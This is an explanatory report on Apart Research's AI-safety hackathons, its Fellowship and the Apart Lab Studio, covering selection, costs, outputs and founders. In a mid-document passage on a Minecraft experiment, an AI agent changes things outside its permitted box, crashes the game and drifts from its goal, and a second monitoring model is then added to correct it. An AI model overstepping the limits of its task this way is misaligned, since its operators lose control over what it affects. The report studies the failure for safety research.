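# The Apart Lab Studio and the change in Apart Research's fellowship programme, 2024–2026

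## How did Apart Research's fellowship work before the Studio?

Apart Research is a remote nonprofit that brings newcomers into AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In its first two years it ran two main programmes: weekend research hackathons, called Sprints, and a part-time Fellowship, at first named Apart Lab. In the Fellowship, a team from a Sprint spent several months developing its project into a scientific paper. A team that did well in a Sprint could go straight into the Fellowship until late 2024, when Apart added the Apart Lab Studio, a programme lasting some weeks, between the two.

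Esben Kran started Apart in 2022. According to Apart Research's *Esben Kran*, a biographical page partly in his own words, he had gone to the San Francisco Bay Area that year to look for work on brain-computer interfaces. Conversations with AI safety researchers there made him reconsider when to expect artificial general intelligence, and he noticed that GitHub's coding assistant was already writing more than 15% of his code. Kran writes that he founded Apart, but in a funding proposal from late 2024, Apart Research calls him a co-founder without naming another. By early 2024 he was running Apart with Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, a physicist who had worked at ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests what AI models can do.

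Most of the money came from grants. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended two grants totalling $130,050 for four hackathons. Apart said in its late-2024 proposal that it had raised more than $500,000 over the previous twelve months, from sources including the Long-Term Future Fund, the Foresight Institute and ACX Grants. Partner organisations sponsored individual events, but Apart relied on a few funders for its general running costs, as Kran acknowledged during a shortfall in 2025 in reply to the forum post *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*. Apart's budgets also include fees for fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity lends a project its legal status and handles some of its administration.

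### The Sprint

The organisers announced the earliest hackathon for 30 September 2022 in *Black Box Investigations Research Hackathon*. Part of their aim was to find out whether the format could produce real research, make participants more confident as researchers and offer a scalable way into the field. Participants probed language models somewhat as a psychologist probes a subject, and each group finished with a presentation of under five minutes. Judges gave marks out of ten for criteria such as novelty, reproducibility and relevance to the long-term alignment of language models. If the event went well, the organisers planned to repeat it with other research topics.

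Apart ran many hackathons, and its own counts of them start in November 2022. By the spring of 2023 the format had mostly settled. *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons* invited people of all skill levels to form teams of one to five, online or at a local site, and submit a PDF report for expert review.

An event on AI and democracy in May 2024 shows how these weekends worked. The announcement, *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, was aimed at researchers, cybersecurity professionals and governance experts, but anyone could sign up, and people could come for only part of the weekend. On Friday at 7 p.m. Central European time, the organisers gave an introduction, an expert gave a talk, and participants split into teams. Work began at 8:30 p.m. Apart supplied code templates and a list of ideas, such as training agents to skew poll results, and mentors were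 available to discuss plans. Teams had until 4 a.m. on Monday to submit a report that summarised their findings and discussed what they meant for AI safety. This gave them about 55 hours, though Apart and its participants usually give the length as 48. Reviewers read the reports, and the teams gave short talks at an award ceremony on Wednesday. The top prize was $1,000.

Many teams met for the first time that weekend. Akash Kundu, who later became a fellow, took part in an earlier Sprint from India with teammates in New York and Taiwan. Others gathered in person at sites hosted by local groups, while Apart provided the topic, speakers and judging. For one event, EA Tech London and Safe AI London streamed the keynote to a room in London, helped people find teams and listed research opportunities through Apart Lab among the prizes.

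### The Fellowship

Apart chose fellows from promising Sprint teams, based on the judges' reviews, and wrote in late 2024 that it disregarded CVs when choosing them. New members signed Apart Research's *Apart Lab Agreement*, which opens by congratulating them on their invitation.

In early 2024, Apart Research described the Fellowship as an online programme of three to six months in a funding proposal on the donation platform Manifund. By the end of the year it gave the length as four to six months. Fellows worked part-time, so that an engineer could keep a full-time job while trying out research. Each project had four stages, each with a deliverable that Apart reviewed, and Apart met with the team weekly. In its *Follow the Lab Agreement*, Apart asks for at least ten hours a week and warns that a team of fewer than three will probably need more. These rules also cover the Studio, so they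 date from late 2024 or after.

In return, fellows got research guidance from mentors, a project manager, computing resources and internal peer review before releasing their work. Apart also helped with travel to conferences. At the start of 2024, it had no general stipend. In the Manifund proposal, Apart asked for $30,000 for stipends of $1,000 per fellow, tied to milestones, and $10,000 for about 200 hours of outside mentors' time. A thousand dollars is a token sum for several months of part-time work, so the programme must have suited people with another income or a place at a university.

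The fellows ran their own projects and were expected to lead-author a peer-reviewed paper or produce something of similar weight. Apart had settled on this goal early. In 2023, when it raised money through *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, one donor, Renan Araujo, wondered whether the emphasis on publishing was a mistake. He had run an Apart event with about 30 participants for a Brazilian talent programme and liked the model, but he was less sure about the quality of the work that came out of the hackathon weekends. Kran replied that people in AI safety underrated academic publication as a way to incubate research, because teams have to finish a product by a deadline and along the way also produce a preprint, a code repository, and perhaps a poster and a project website. Araujo had already partly accepted the case for publishing, since conferences and journals would give the teams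 outside criticism that a hackathon jury could not.

The best-documented case is a hackathon that Apart ran with METR in March 2024. METR wanted tasks on which to test AI models, and the 168 participants produced 230 ideas, 108 written specifications and 28 working implementations. Ten of the people who had built implementations then joined the Fellowship and started five research projects of their own. Six months later, workshops at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had accepted papers from two of the projects. The other three were still in progress, although the programme was supposed to last six months at most. Six of the ten fellows were moving into AI safety from careers in technology and cybersecurity, and four were still students.

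Ten part-time newcomers produced two workshop papers in half a year, which is a respectable result. That pace also gives an idea of how much slower the second step was than the first.

### What Apart meant by "incubating"

The Manifund proposal is the fullest statement from this period of Apart's theory of change, its account of how its activities would lower the risk of existential catastrophe from AI. Apart reasoned that the field had too few researchers and too little mentoring, and that much of the available talent lived far from the established programmes in London and Berkeley. Sprints would find these people and give them a first project. The Fellowship would turn the project into a paper with the newcomer as first author. The paper would help its author get a research job, and both the research and the researcher would then make AI safer.

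Apart used the word "incubate" for both its Sprints and its Fellowship. It called the Sprints incubators of research, by which it meant research projects. Its example was a Sprint on how systems of several AI agents fail, held with the Cooperative AI Foundation, which yielded 21 submissions, two NeurIPS workshop papers and two contributions to a larger report on the subject. It called the Fellowship an incubator of researchers, who learned to do research by leading a study under supervision. The targets in Apart's proposal match these meanings: 1,000 new Sprint participants in the first half of 2024, 30 fellows in the spring cohorts, and more graduates in research posts. Apart set no target for new organisations or companies.

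The first stages seem to have worked. By early 2024 Apart had run 19 Sprints, with 1,248 participants and 209 submitted projects. The Fellowship was much smaller, with 24 fellows in 2023, of whom ten had completed their research when Apart wrote the proposal. Their work had led to three papers at major conferences or their workshops, and another five were under review.

The later links are harder to judge. Participants reported that a Sprint had raised their likelihood of working on AI safety by about nine percentage points, but this was self-reported after an enjoyable weekend, and Kran admitted in 2023 that Apart had lacked the capacity to follow everyone's career. Two fellows were "on track" for research positions at Oxford. A reviewer of the Manifund proposal asked how anyone could know that such people would not have found something just as good without Apart. Apart replied that a peer-reviewed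 paper, preferably as first author, is nearly necessary for a research career, and that hackathon teams seldom get that far alone. It supported the first claim by citing fellows whose job interviews had been mostly about their Apart project. Its only evidence for the second was the fellows' own belief that they could not have done it without help, and it conceded that evidence for this claim was harder to find.

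The reviewer's worry has some force, because Apart chose fellows who had done well in front of a jury, and such people are more likely than most to succeed anyway. Apart had a fair reply to the related question of whether donors should simply fund individuals. Donors can only fund people they have heard of, while a Sprint open to everyone finds people no funder would have thought to look for.

### Growth in 2024, and the gap

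The Fellowship roughly doubled during 2024, from 17 fellows on 7 projects in the first quarter to 35 fellows on 11 projects in the third, according to Apart's late-2024 proposal. The average team grew from about 2.4 members to 3.2. Apart's staff also grew, from the equivalent of two full-time employees for much of 2023 to four by early 2024 and eight by the end of that year. The eight included a research project manager who supervised the teams.

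The Sprints also grew, reaching a total of just over 2,100 participants by late 2024. That was about 850 more than in the Manifund proposal, so Apart probably missed its target of 1,000 new participants by the middle of the year. Participants had submitted more than 350 projects, and the number of peer-reviewed papers since 2023 had reached 13.

Apart estimated that it could run a hackathon for as little as $30 per participant, whereas a fellow cost about $3,300 in direct expenses, not counting mentors' unpaid time. The choice of fellows therefore mattered a great deal, and Apart based it mainly on one weekend's work. A weekend is long enough to show whether someone has ideas and can get along with strangers under pressure, but it is a poor test of whether they will still be rerunning experiments in month four, with a job and perhaps a family, or can write a paper that reviewers will accept.

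Apart acknowledged this risk in its Manifund proposal. The proposal includes a premortem, an exercise in which the applicant imagines that the project has failed and asks why, and lists "poor selection of Apart Lab fellows" as one possible cause. Fellows might lack the skills or be unable to take part for practical reasons. Apart proposed to judge candidates better, both on their conduct during the Sprint and in "an initial trial phase", but did not specify the trial's length or content. Apart was evidently using some check after the weekend, or at least planning one, but it was not yet a programme with its own output. In November 2025, Apart said that in 2023 the Fellowship was the only thing it had offered after a hackathon.

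The jump from a Sprint to the Fellowship was also awkward for participants. Four to six months at ten hours a week is roughly 170 to 260 hours per person, and teams had to decide whether to commit to this with only a short report and some reviewers' comments to go on. Apart offered little to those who were not invited or did not have the time. Yashvardhan Sharma, another 2023 donor, had recommended mentoring teams after the hackathon so that the best ideas would not be abandoned, and Kran had replied that Apart Lab already did this. Apart Lab mentored 24 people in a year when more than 1,000 took part in the Sprints. A team that needed two more weeks to work on a promising result, or a month to find out whether it could become a paper, had to commit to the full Fellowship or continue alone.

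## What is the Apart Lab Studio, and why did Apart add it?

The Apart Lab Studio, later called Apart Studio, gives a Sprint team about two weeks to turn its weekend report into something worth publishing, then an optional period of about four more weeks to write a research proposal. Apart uses the Studio to decide which teams to take into the Fellowship. Participants do most of the work on their own, with occasional advice from Apart's staff.

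### From weekend report to research proposal

Suppose three people meet at a Sprint and spend the weekend testing whether a language model changes its answers when the user flatters it. The judges like their report, and Apart emails them an invitation. Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application* gives them 13 to 15 days to submit a polished blog post or something similar. Members can drop out at this point, and each one who wants to continue must fill in the submission form.

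Apart wants to see a clear improvement on the Sprint report. Much of the advice is about presentation, such as avoiding jargon, linking to explainers and improving the plots. Apart also advises teams to find the work most similar to their own, explain how theirs differs and ask why nobody has done it already, which few teams will have had time to do during the weekend. Teams can run new experiments too. The flattery team could try more prompts and estimate the uncertainty in its results, but Apart warns that teams that also try to improve their methods are likely to take on too much.

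A good post makes the research easier for others to use, and the team can show it to employers. It is also the team's application for the rest of the Studio. Apart's staff use the draft to judge how clearly the team can explain its ideas, and send comments along with their decision. The team then makes its final edits and publishes, and can stop there. The naming is a little confusing, because Apart Research's guide for participants, *Welcome to the Apart Lab Studio!*, refers to teams as members of the Studio before they have written the post they apply with.

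The second stage takes about four weeks. Apart tells participants that it is optional and may not suit everyone's circumstances. Those who continue write a formal research proposal, possibly as part of a funding application, and can change who is on the team. The stage is meant to help them find out whether AI safety research suits them and practise writing proposals and grant applications. Apart is therefore incubating a research project and the researchers behind it. The guide has no step for founding an organisation, such as writing a business plan or setting up a legal entity.

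Participants can use a wiki with guides, templates and video walkthroughs. They can also book Studio Hours, feedback sessions with Apart's staff in a Discord voice channel. They are required to book only one session during the whole Studio, while fellows meet their mentors and project managers every week. Studio participants also fill in a short form each week. Apart explains in *Weekly Progress Forms* that the forms show its staff where a project is stuck and how they might speed it up. The forms are also meant to keep participants accountable and make them sum up what they found that week.

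At the end, Apart may invite the teams with the most suitable proposals to the Fellowship. It also wants fellows who are committed to good research, work well remotely and have enough time. If Apart turns down a team's proposal, it may still invite reliable members of that team to join another one.

Apart later lengthened the programme. *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, Apart Research's description of its fellowships, gives two to three weeks for the write-up and about five for the proposal stage. It also calls the five weeks the main programme, although the guide had presented them as optional. Elsewhere Apart has given the Studio's total length as four weeks or as four to six, perhaps because it did not always count the write-up. A team that completes both stages should expect to spend six to eight weeks.

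### An added stage, not a replacement

Apart's documents give slightly different dates for the start of the Studio. JaimeRV (2025), in *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent*, a fundraising post written for Apart, dates it to late 2024, while Apart's impact page mentions it in a passage about 2023. The late-2024 date has much better support. Apart's early-2024 funding proposal has no stage between the Sprints and the Fellowship, and both JaimeRV and Apart's 2025 emergency funding campaign count Studio participants from December 2024. Apart probably applied the current names to earlier work on its impact page.

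The Fellowship continued after the Studio opened, and its aim was still a published paper. The two programmes compare as follows:

| | Studio | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 6 weeks at first, later 7–8 | 3–6 months in early 2024, later 12–24 weeks |
| Output | A public write-up, then a research proposal | A peer-reviewed paper |
| Selection | Usually the top 5–20% of Sprint projects | Usually about 40% of Studio participants |
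| Support | Guides, computing resources, Studio Hours on request | Also a project manager, weekly meetings and more contact with research advisers |
| Hours | At least 10 a week | At least 10 a week, more near deadlines |
| Stipend | None by default | None by default |
| Average cost to Apart | About $1,000 per person | About $5,000 per person |

The Studio lengthened the route to a paper for successful teams. Apart Research later gave four to eight months as the typical time from the Sprint to the end of the Fellowship, up from three to six. A team may recover some of the extra time during the Fellowship, since starting with a finished proposal leaves less planning to do.

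### Why Apart wanted a filter

Apart said it added the Studio for efficiency. The Fellowship was growing fast and took months of staff time per team, so Apart needed a less time-consuming way to find out who would make good use of a place.

The Studio also fits the theory of change that JaimeRV sets out, which is much like Apart's early-2024 version but with one more selection stage. Apart looks for people with experience in fields such as physics, biology, economics and engineering, and offers more support at each stage to those whose work is good enough. Even those who stay in their old field may have contributed useful research, and partner organisations see new ideas and possible recruits.

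Apart still chooses people by their work rather than their credentials, so the Sprint report serves as the application to the Studio. Revising a report in response to criticism and then planning a study are both part of a researcher's job, so they give Apart evidence that an application essay can't.

JaimeRV calls the result a funnel with "a wide entry and a narrow exit". Apart would rather put its resources into the most promising people and projects than take everyone through to the end, and it regards departures after a Sprint or the Studio as "a feature". Those who leave have some research experience and a piece of work to show for it. The guide for participants puts this more gently, promising them research experience, contact with experienced researchers and a place in Apart's community whether or not they get into the Fellowship. The two accounts are compatible, but JaimeRV's funding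 post makes it clearer that Apart expects most participants to leave before the Fellowship.

Speed was another advantage. Apart holds Sprints about once a month, while many other programmes take in a new group only a few times a year. Apart can therefore offer a promising team the next step while the work is still fresh.

### How selective is the route, and what does it save?

Of 100 projects submitted to Sprints, Apart would usually invite between 5 and 20 to the Studio. If 40% of those continued, between two and eight would reach the Fellowship. These figures are rough because Apart gives the first rate for projects and the second for participants, and teams can change along the way. Apart also doesn't make clear whether the 40% is calculated from all Studio teams or leaves out teams that Apart rejects after the blog post. If it leaves them out, the share of projects that reach the Fellowship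 is lower than 2–8%.

*Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes acceptance rates below 5% as very common for opportunities in AI safety, so Apart's 2–8% is not unusual. That figure understates the chances of a team that wants to continue, however, because many people come to a Sprint only for the weekend. The Sprint judges also still do most of the selecting. Even at the 8% end, they turn away 80 of the 100 projects, while the Studio removes another 12. The Studio can reject a team that the judges overrated, but good teams that they overlooked never reach it. It helps such teams only if the cheaper places allow Apart to invite more of them.

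The costs per place suggest how much Apart might save. A Studio place costs $1,000 and a Fellowship place costs $5,000. If 40% of Studio participants continue to the Fellowship, each fellow requires 2.5 Studio places and one Fellowship place, for a total of $7,500. Putting all 2.5 participants straight into the Fellowship would cost $12,500 and, assuming only one of them was suited to it, would still produce one good fellow. At these prices and on the same assumption, the Studio saves money as long as fewer than 80% of its participants continue.

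The Sprint adds a little to both totals. JaimeRV estimates that a hackathon costs about $12,500 for 300 or more people, or about $42 each. Between 2% and 8% of them reach the Fellowship, so the Sprint costs between $500 and $2,100 per fellow.

The comparison favours the Studio, though, because Apart could instead have picked one of the 2.5 on the strength of the Sprint alone, for $5,000. The Studio raises the cost per fellow by 50%, to $7,500, so it has to raise the fellows' success rate by 50% to pay for itself. For example, if 40% of fellows chosen straight from Sprints would succeed, each success would cost $12,500. With the Studio, 60% would have to succeed to match that cost. Six weeks of real work should be a much better test than one weekend, so an improvement of this size is possible. JaimeRV gives no completion rates from before and after the change that would show whether it happened.

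Both calculations also assume that the people Apart turned away would have gained little from the Fellowship. Some of them might have started slowly but written a good paper with five months of supervision. But the calculations also leave out the value of what participants produce in the Studio. JaimeRV reports that in recent rounds many proposals became NeurIPS workshop papers directly. If so, the $2,500 paid for research as well as selection.

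The prices are averages from recent cohorts, and adding a person to an existing cohort costs Apart considerably less. The prices exclude computing resources from Apart's partners, worth more than $1,000 per Studio participant and $5,000 per fellow. Most of the money pays for staff; salaries made up nearly three quarters of the twelve-month budget that Apart Research published in 2025. So turning someone away mainly frees a project manager's time, and saves Apart little cash unless it can run the programme with fewer staff.

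### Unpaid work and scarce experts

Neither the Studio nor the Fellowship pays participants by default. Someone who completes both at their later lengths, working the minimum of ten hours a week, puts in 190 to 320 hours. This is hard to reconcile with Apart's aim of judging people only by their work, because good work takes time and some people have much less time to spare. Apart has observed that teams that put in more hours produce stronger results. A participant with young children or a second job may lose out to a less able one with free evenings.

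Apart replies that the programmes are remote and flexible enough to combine with a full-time job. This is an advantage over programmes that require people to move or resign. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are*, a 2025 post introducing a 14-week part-time course, argues that full-time fellowships abroad shut out many skilled engineers and researchers. In *tilmanr's shortform*, tilmanr also lists relocation, working hours and financial security among the reasons capable people don't apply to the established programmes. For someone with a mortgage, unpaid evening work alongside a salary may be safer than a few well-paid months with no job afterwards.

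The reply is weaker for people who have no salary. According to Apart Research, 74% of participants are working professionals and 26% are students, and the median participant has 4.3 years of professional experience. These shares add up to 100%, so no one is counted as neither employed nor studying. Apart may have sorted everyone into two groups, but the figures would also fit a programme that people can join only if they have another source of support.

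Paying every participant even $20 an hour, for ten hours a week over six weeks, would come to $1,200 each, which is more than a Studio place costs now. Anthropic's fellowship for AI safety researchers, which is full-time and lasts four months, offers $3,850 a week, so one week's stipend would cover almost four Studio places. Apart instead offers non-cash support, and its research managers help teams apply for outside grants. It could also pay only those who could not otherwise take part. The organisers of a later fellowship connected with Apart, on using formal methods to make software secure, do something similar. They invite applicants to request a stipend if they need one to participate.

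Apart also tries to use less of experts' time. Project managers do most of the work of supporting Fellowship teams, with what Apart calls "low-touch expert involvement", so that a shortage of senior researchers does not limit the number of teams. The Studio can use even less expert time, since a participant can meet the requirements with a single feedback session. Apart nevertheless advertises the Studio as "immediate expert support". How far that is true must depend on who is available and how often a team asks.

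A good project manager can tell whether a team meets its deadlines, writes clearly and has read the relevant literature. A generalist has more trouble noticing that an experiment doesn't measure what the team thinks it does, and Apart's projects range from the inner workings of language models to cybersecurity and biological risks. Weak advice wastes a team's time, and in the Studio, a poor judgement can also end the team's chance of a Fellowship place.

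Apart's answer is partly that teams would often get no support otherwise. JaimeRV presents it as a strength that Apart can start a programme in a new area within weeks, even where mentors are scarce. Teams that want close supervision can consider the Partnered Fellowships, in which outside researchers set the agenda and mentor participants. Peer review is also a useful check on finished research, but it comes months after the Studio and covers only the projects Apart chose to continue.

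## Did the Studio incubate new organisations and startups?

Apart does not credit the Studio with any organisation or company. The two founders Apart names came through its hackathons and the Fellowship. The Studio produced write-ups, research proposals and a few workshop papers.

### What came out of the Studio

The Studio has been small. Apart Research counted 40 participants by the middle of 2025, about half a year after the first started, and 45 by November.

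The "many" Studio proposals that became NeurIPS workshop papers were probably only a handful. Apart lists four such papers by its teams between June and November 2025, plus one that followed up a hackathon project, and some of these may have been written by fellows rather than Studio participants. One of the four earned a spotlight at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Workshops are easier to get into than the main conference, but this is still a good result for people who started from a weekend report. Another team won £60,000 in research grants from the UK AI Security Institute with Apart's support, though Apart doesn't say which programme the team was in.

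*Detecting AI agent failure modes in simulations* is a good example of this kind of work. Michael Andrzejewski wrote the code at Apart's Agent Security Hackathon, and his teammate Melwina Albuquerque polished the report. Andrzejewski then turned it into a public post with feedback from four people at Apart. He doesn't mention the Studio by name, but teams in its first stage are likewise expected to turn a weekend report into a polished post.

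The experiment put an AI agent, a language model that could type commands, into the video game Minecraft. Its task was to make as many diamonds as possible inside a box 100 blocks wide, 100 deep and 320 high without affecting anything outside. One command can fill at most 32,768 blocks, so filling the box takes about 100 commands. A program repeatedly prompted the model to continue. The model's context always included its original instructions, but only its last ten actions.

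At first the agent tried all sorts of commands, spawning chests of diamonds, changing things outside the box and crashing the game. Andrzejewski told it to use only the fill command, which mostly solved these problems, but he then noticed a subtler one. For the first five to ten actions the agent placed only diamond blocks. Around action 14, in several trials, it started placing diamond ore, and at action 22 it filled an area with gold ore. Over the next 20 actions it used other materials, including glass, and seemed to be building a castle out of valuable blocks.

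Andrzejewski calls this goal drift. He suspects that the model occasionally picks an unlikely word, such as "diamond_ore" instead of "diamond_block", and then continues the pattern because the slip is now among its recent actions. To correct this, he added a second model, with no memory of earlier checks, that periodically reviewed the agent's actions and restated the goal when the agent had strayed. The agent failed in all five initial runs and succeeded in all five final runs.

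Ten runs are not many, but if Andrzejewski's changes had made no difference, such a clean split would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the second model, because he also changed the prompt and doesn't make clear which version the failed runs used. He writes that the second model eliminated the drift, but also that it struggled to recognise subtle drift. He didn't test his explanation either, for example by deleting the first slip from the agent's history to see whether it would stay on course. Gold ore is a clear failure, but the first slip, to diamond ore, may not have been one, because diamond ore contains diamonds and the prompt told the agent to maximise diamonds "in every way possible".

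Anyone can rerun this neat small experiment from the public code. Andrzejewski thinks developers could test medical or financial agents in simulations before releasing them, and a company could perhaps sell this testing as a service. But the next steps he proposes are all technical, such as giving the agent screenshots or a more complex task like building a city.

### The founders Apart names

Cameron Tice founded Geodesic Research, which does safety research on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In *Hacking away at p(doom)*, Prince and Josh name Geodesic as a sponsor of a hackathon they organised as interns at Entrepreneurs First, a company that helps people build startups. According to Apart Research, Tice said his life changed the moment he applied for an Apart hackathon. Apart does not link him to the Studio or mention any money, legal help or founder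 training for Geodesic.

Zainab Ali Majid, a co-founder of Asymmetric Security, spent over five years leading investigations of cyberattacks at the security firm Stroz Friedberg, according to Entrepreneurs First. She then joined a Fellowship team that reviewed CyberSecEval, Meta's cybersecurity tests for its Llama language models. In late 2024, before the Studio had taken any participants, Apart Research reported the team's review as one of two workshop papers from the METR hackathon.

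Majid and Alexis Carlier, who had led AI security programmes at the research organisation RAND, started Asymmetric in 2025. The company uses AI to investigate cyberattacks such as hacked business email accounts, and advertises these investigations at half the price other firms charge. SecurityWeek's *Asymmetric Security Emerges From Stealth With $4.2 Million in Funding* lists Susa Ventures as the lead investor and Halcyon Ventures, Overlook Ventures and unnamed individuals as the other investors. It does not list Apart as an investor.

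Apart writes that Majid used her Fellowship experience to "pivot from digital forensics" to founding the company. This is a little misleading, because the company does digital forensics. Asymmetric Security's *Founding Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement, describes the firm as the first "AI-native" one in digital forensics and incident response. The firm also builds training scenarios and tests meant to improve the cyberdefence abilities of the leading AI companies' models. Majid's old profession was her main qualification for starting it, and the Fellowship added some AI research and a publication.

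Apart's staff did help her in another way, which Apart doesn't mention in its funding post. Majid says she met Jacob Haimes, who worked with Apart, while taking a course from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety. He encouraged her to see her security background as a strength and brought her into the CyberSecEval team. He later suggested her to Kran, who introduced her to Carlier. Carlier was already on Entrepreneurs First's programme and looking for a cybersecurity expert to start a company with, and Majid joined him there.

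People who knew her work introduced the two future co-founders as a favour. Such an introduction is one of the most useful things an incubator can do, but Entrepreneurs First had the programme for building a company.

A list of job placements that Apart Research gave during its 2025 funding campaign includes a possible third founder. The entry is "Cofounder of stealth AI safety startup @ $20M valuation", with no name, date or Apart programme. The startup could be Asymmetric, which also began in stealth in 2025. In that case, Apart has told donors about two founders rather than three.

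### Apart's own case for startups

Apart's leaders were interested in companies well before the Studio opened. In 2023 Apart Research was planning a hackathon on research entrepreneurship, and Kran, its co-founder, has argued that the AI safety field makes too little use of commercial markets.

Apart Research's *Can startups be impactful in AI safety* describes a weekend event for which 101 people signed up and teams submitted 11 final entries. Each entry was a four-page report on a problem, a proposed solution and its risks. For a company to do good, Apart said, its profits must depend on improving safety, its founders must have deep technical knowledge, and it must not compete with companies trying to build artificial general intelligence.

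Businesses that meet the first condition are hard to find. Customers will pay to avoid harms they already suffer, such as hacked email, but may not pay much to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. One team proposed a marketplace where AI companies would offer bounties for solving safety problems, and planned to start with non-catastrophic risks to attract more participants. A reviewer who had launched something similar two years earlier warned that such a platform soon stops growing because the community is so small. Kran doubted that companies had many valuable problems they could hand to outsiders without revealing trade secrets.

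Apart was "cautiously optimistic" about startups afterwards. Its evidence was mainly the participants' enthusiasm. One of them, Mustafa Yasir, said the weekend had completely changed his idea of what working on AI safety means. Two teams asked Apart to keep their projects private, and Apart hoped these were turning into companies but didn't report whether they did.

Apart also organised a hackathon on entrepreneurship. CEEALAR's *AI Safety Entrepreneurship Hackathon*, the announcement for a local site in Blackpool, offered participants the chance to find co-founders and turn research ideas into products. It also mentioned a planned incubator, Pathfinders, to support promising teams afterwards. Apart evidently thought startup teams needed something different from its research programmes. It is unclear whether Pathfinders opened, and Apart did not mention it when describing its programmes to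 donors in 2025.

Kran and his colleague Finn Metz did start a company accelerator, but outside Apart. *Inside Seldon Lab*, an event announcement, names the two as co-founders of Seldon, and Seldon's *Developing the Future of AI Safety Acceleration* offers startups seed funding and contact with investors and mentors. Seldon's *Build the Future of AI Safety* announced an invitation-only first cohort in San Francisco in 2025. According to Seldon Lab, the companies in its first batch raised more than $10 million and sold to Anthropic and xAI. Six more teams were due to present their work at a demo day in April 2026.

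Seldon's startups did not come from the Studio, and Apart does not claim them. Kran has listed Apart Research and Seldon as separate organisations. Kran and Metz were advisers to Apart by mid-2025, and this overlap in people may explain why someone would think the Studio was a startup incubator.

### How the Studio compares with a venture incubator

A venture incubator helps people start an organisation, usually by helping them find partners, advising them on how to run it, and providing some early money or access to funders. For example, MIT's Arts Startup Incubator gives student teams mentors and workshops on products, business models and pitches. In its 2026 edition, ten teams signed up, five reached the final, and the winner received $15,000.

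The fairest comparison is with an incubator for research organisations, since these may have nothing to sell. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety incubation program applications open* describes one in London for founders of technical AI safety organisations:

| | Catalyze Impact | The Studio |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A new research organisation | A public write-up and a research proposal |
| Partners | Participants look for a co-founder and test how well they work together | Participants start with their Sprint team and can change it for the proposal |
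| Advice | Staff, industry experts and experienced entrepreneurs | Mostly Apart's staff, on research and writing |
| Money | A stipend on request, and contact with seed donors and investors | No stipend by default, but computing resources and help with grant applications |

The two programmes overlap most in fundraising. The proposal described in Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* can double as a grant application, and a grant the size of the £60,000 from the UK AI Security Institute could keep a very small research group going for a while. But the grant would fund a research project, and a team that wanted to become an organisation would still have to work out on its own who was in charge, how to employ people and what to do when the money ran out. Apart Research also lets participants list Apart as their affiliation on publications from its programmes, as a university lab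 would, whereas founders would normally want to list their own organisation.

Apart Research set no target for founding startups in its mid-2025 campaign. Its goals were 10 to 15 new papers, at least 30 fellows at any time and jobs for the people it had trained, and it listed startups among the places where they might work. Apart's own language could mislead readers about this. It says it "incubates talent and research", and in the campaign it called the Studio a "4-week accelerator" and counted the 40 people it had "incubated" there. Investors use both words for programmes that build companies.

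A better argument is that the Studio could help prepare founders. Someone who wants to start a research organisation needs an agenda, a team and evidence that the idea works, and might well get all three from a Sprint and the Studio before applying to somewhere like Catalyze. In November 2025 the Studio's earliest participants were less than a year past their first write-up, so there had been little time for this to happen, and some may still found something. If they do, the Studio will have been a place where founders once did research, much like a university department, and few people would call a department a startup incubator because some of its graduates start companies.

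### Would the founders have got there anyway?

Majid has said that all her work in AI security "traces back to my involvement with Apart". She may be right about this history, but donors need to know how much would have been different without Apart. She was already taking a course on AI safety and considering a move into research when she met Haimes. Without him and Kran, she might have met Carlier at one of the London networking events she was attending, found another co-founder or stayed in her job. She cannot observe what would have happened, and neither can Luke Marks, another former fellow, who estimated that the Fellowship had saved him one and a half to two years.

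Apart also chooses which stories to tell. Apart Research links to a list of its "best case studies", and Kran admitted in 2025 that Apart had been surprised by how much anecdotes mattered to funders and had included too few in its applications. People whose Sprint led to nothing further have little reason to write a testimonial. More than 5,000 people had taken part in Apart's hackathons by November 2025, many of them experienced engineers and scientists. Some people in a group like that would start organisations even without Apart.

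The selection can also understate Apart's results. Apart used to collect little data on participants at local sites, and organisers in Paris and at Georgia Tech have told it about career changes missing from its count of 30 placements. The uncounted participants may include founders too.

Several programmes can also take credit for the same person. BlueDot, Apart and Entrepreneurs First all helped Majid and could each reasonably present her as a success, so a donor who added up their results would count her company three times.

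Surveys avoid some of this because they also reach people without a success story. In late 2024, Apart Research reported that hackathon participants gave an average of 8.9 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend the event, but only 5.7 for its effect on their decision to pursue a career in AI safety. A 5.7 is still fairly high for a single weekend, though it is self-reported.

Apart could get better evidence by comparing teams that narrowly qualified for the Studio with teams that narrowly missed out. The judges review every Sprint project, so the two groups should be about equally able, and any large difference between them a year later would probably be due to the Studio. With 45 participants, Apart couldn't measure the effect on something as rare as founding a company, but it might be able to learn whether the Studio makes people more likely to publish or to still be working on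 AI safety a year later.

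## What happened to the programme after the 2025 funding shortfall?

Six months after the Studio opened, Apart Research was running out of money. It expected its funding to end in June 2025 and launched a public campaign for $954,800, enough to employ eight full-time staff for twelve months. Apart warned that without new money it would have to disband a team that had taken two and a half years to build. It survived, but with about half the staff. Over the next year it hired its own researchers and began running fellowships on topics its partners chose. The Studio was still open in November 2025, but its status a year later is unclear.

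### The campaign

Staff pay took up $691,200 of the budget. Apart set aside $102,000 for travel, mainly for the team and its fellows to present their work at conferences, and $54,000 for the direct costs of its programmes. The remaining $107,600 was for overheads such as software, office rent and $47,600 for Ashgro, the charity that acts as Apart's fiscal sponsor. Because most of the budget went on pay, Apart could not save much without losing staff.

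Apart also told donors what it could do with smaller sums. With $120,000, it could keep a presence in the field but would have to cut staff and all its programmes. It needed $238,700 to continue its research and events for three months, and twice that to continue them until the end of the year.

The total on Apart's donation page reached $619,921, or 65% of the target, including money from sources other than the Manifund appeal. At the planned rate of spending, this would have lasted almost eight months. With four staff instead of eight and no other savings, a year would have cost about $609,000. By November 2025 Apart had about four full-time staff, the same as in early 2024. Apart doesn't give the shortfall as the reason for the smaller team, but the figures are consistent with that explanation.

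### Had Apart grown too fast?

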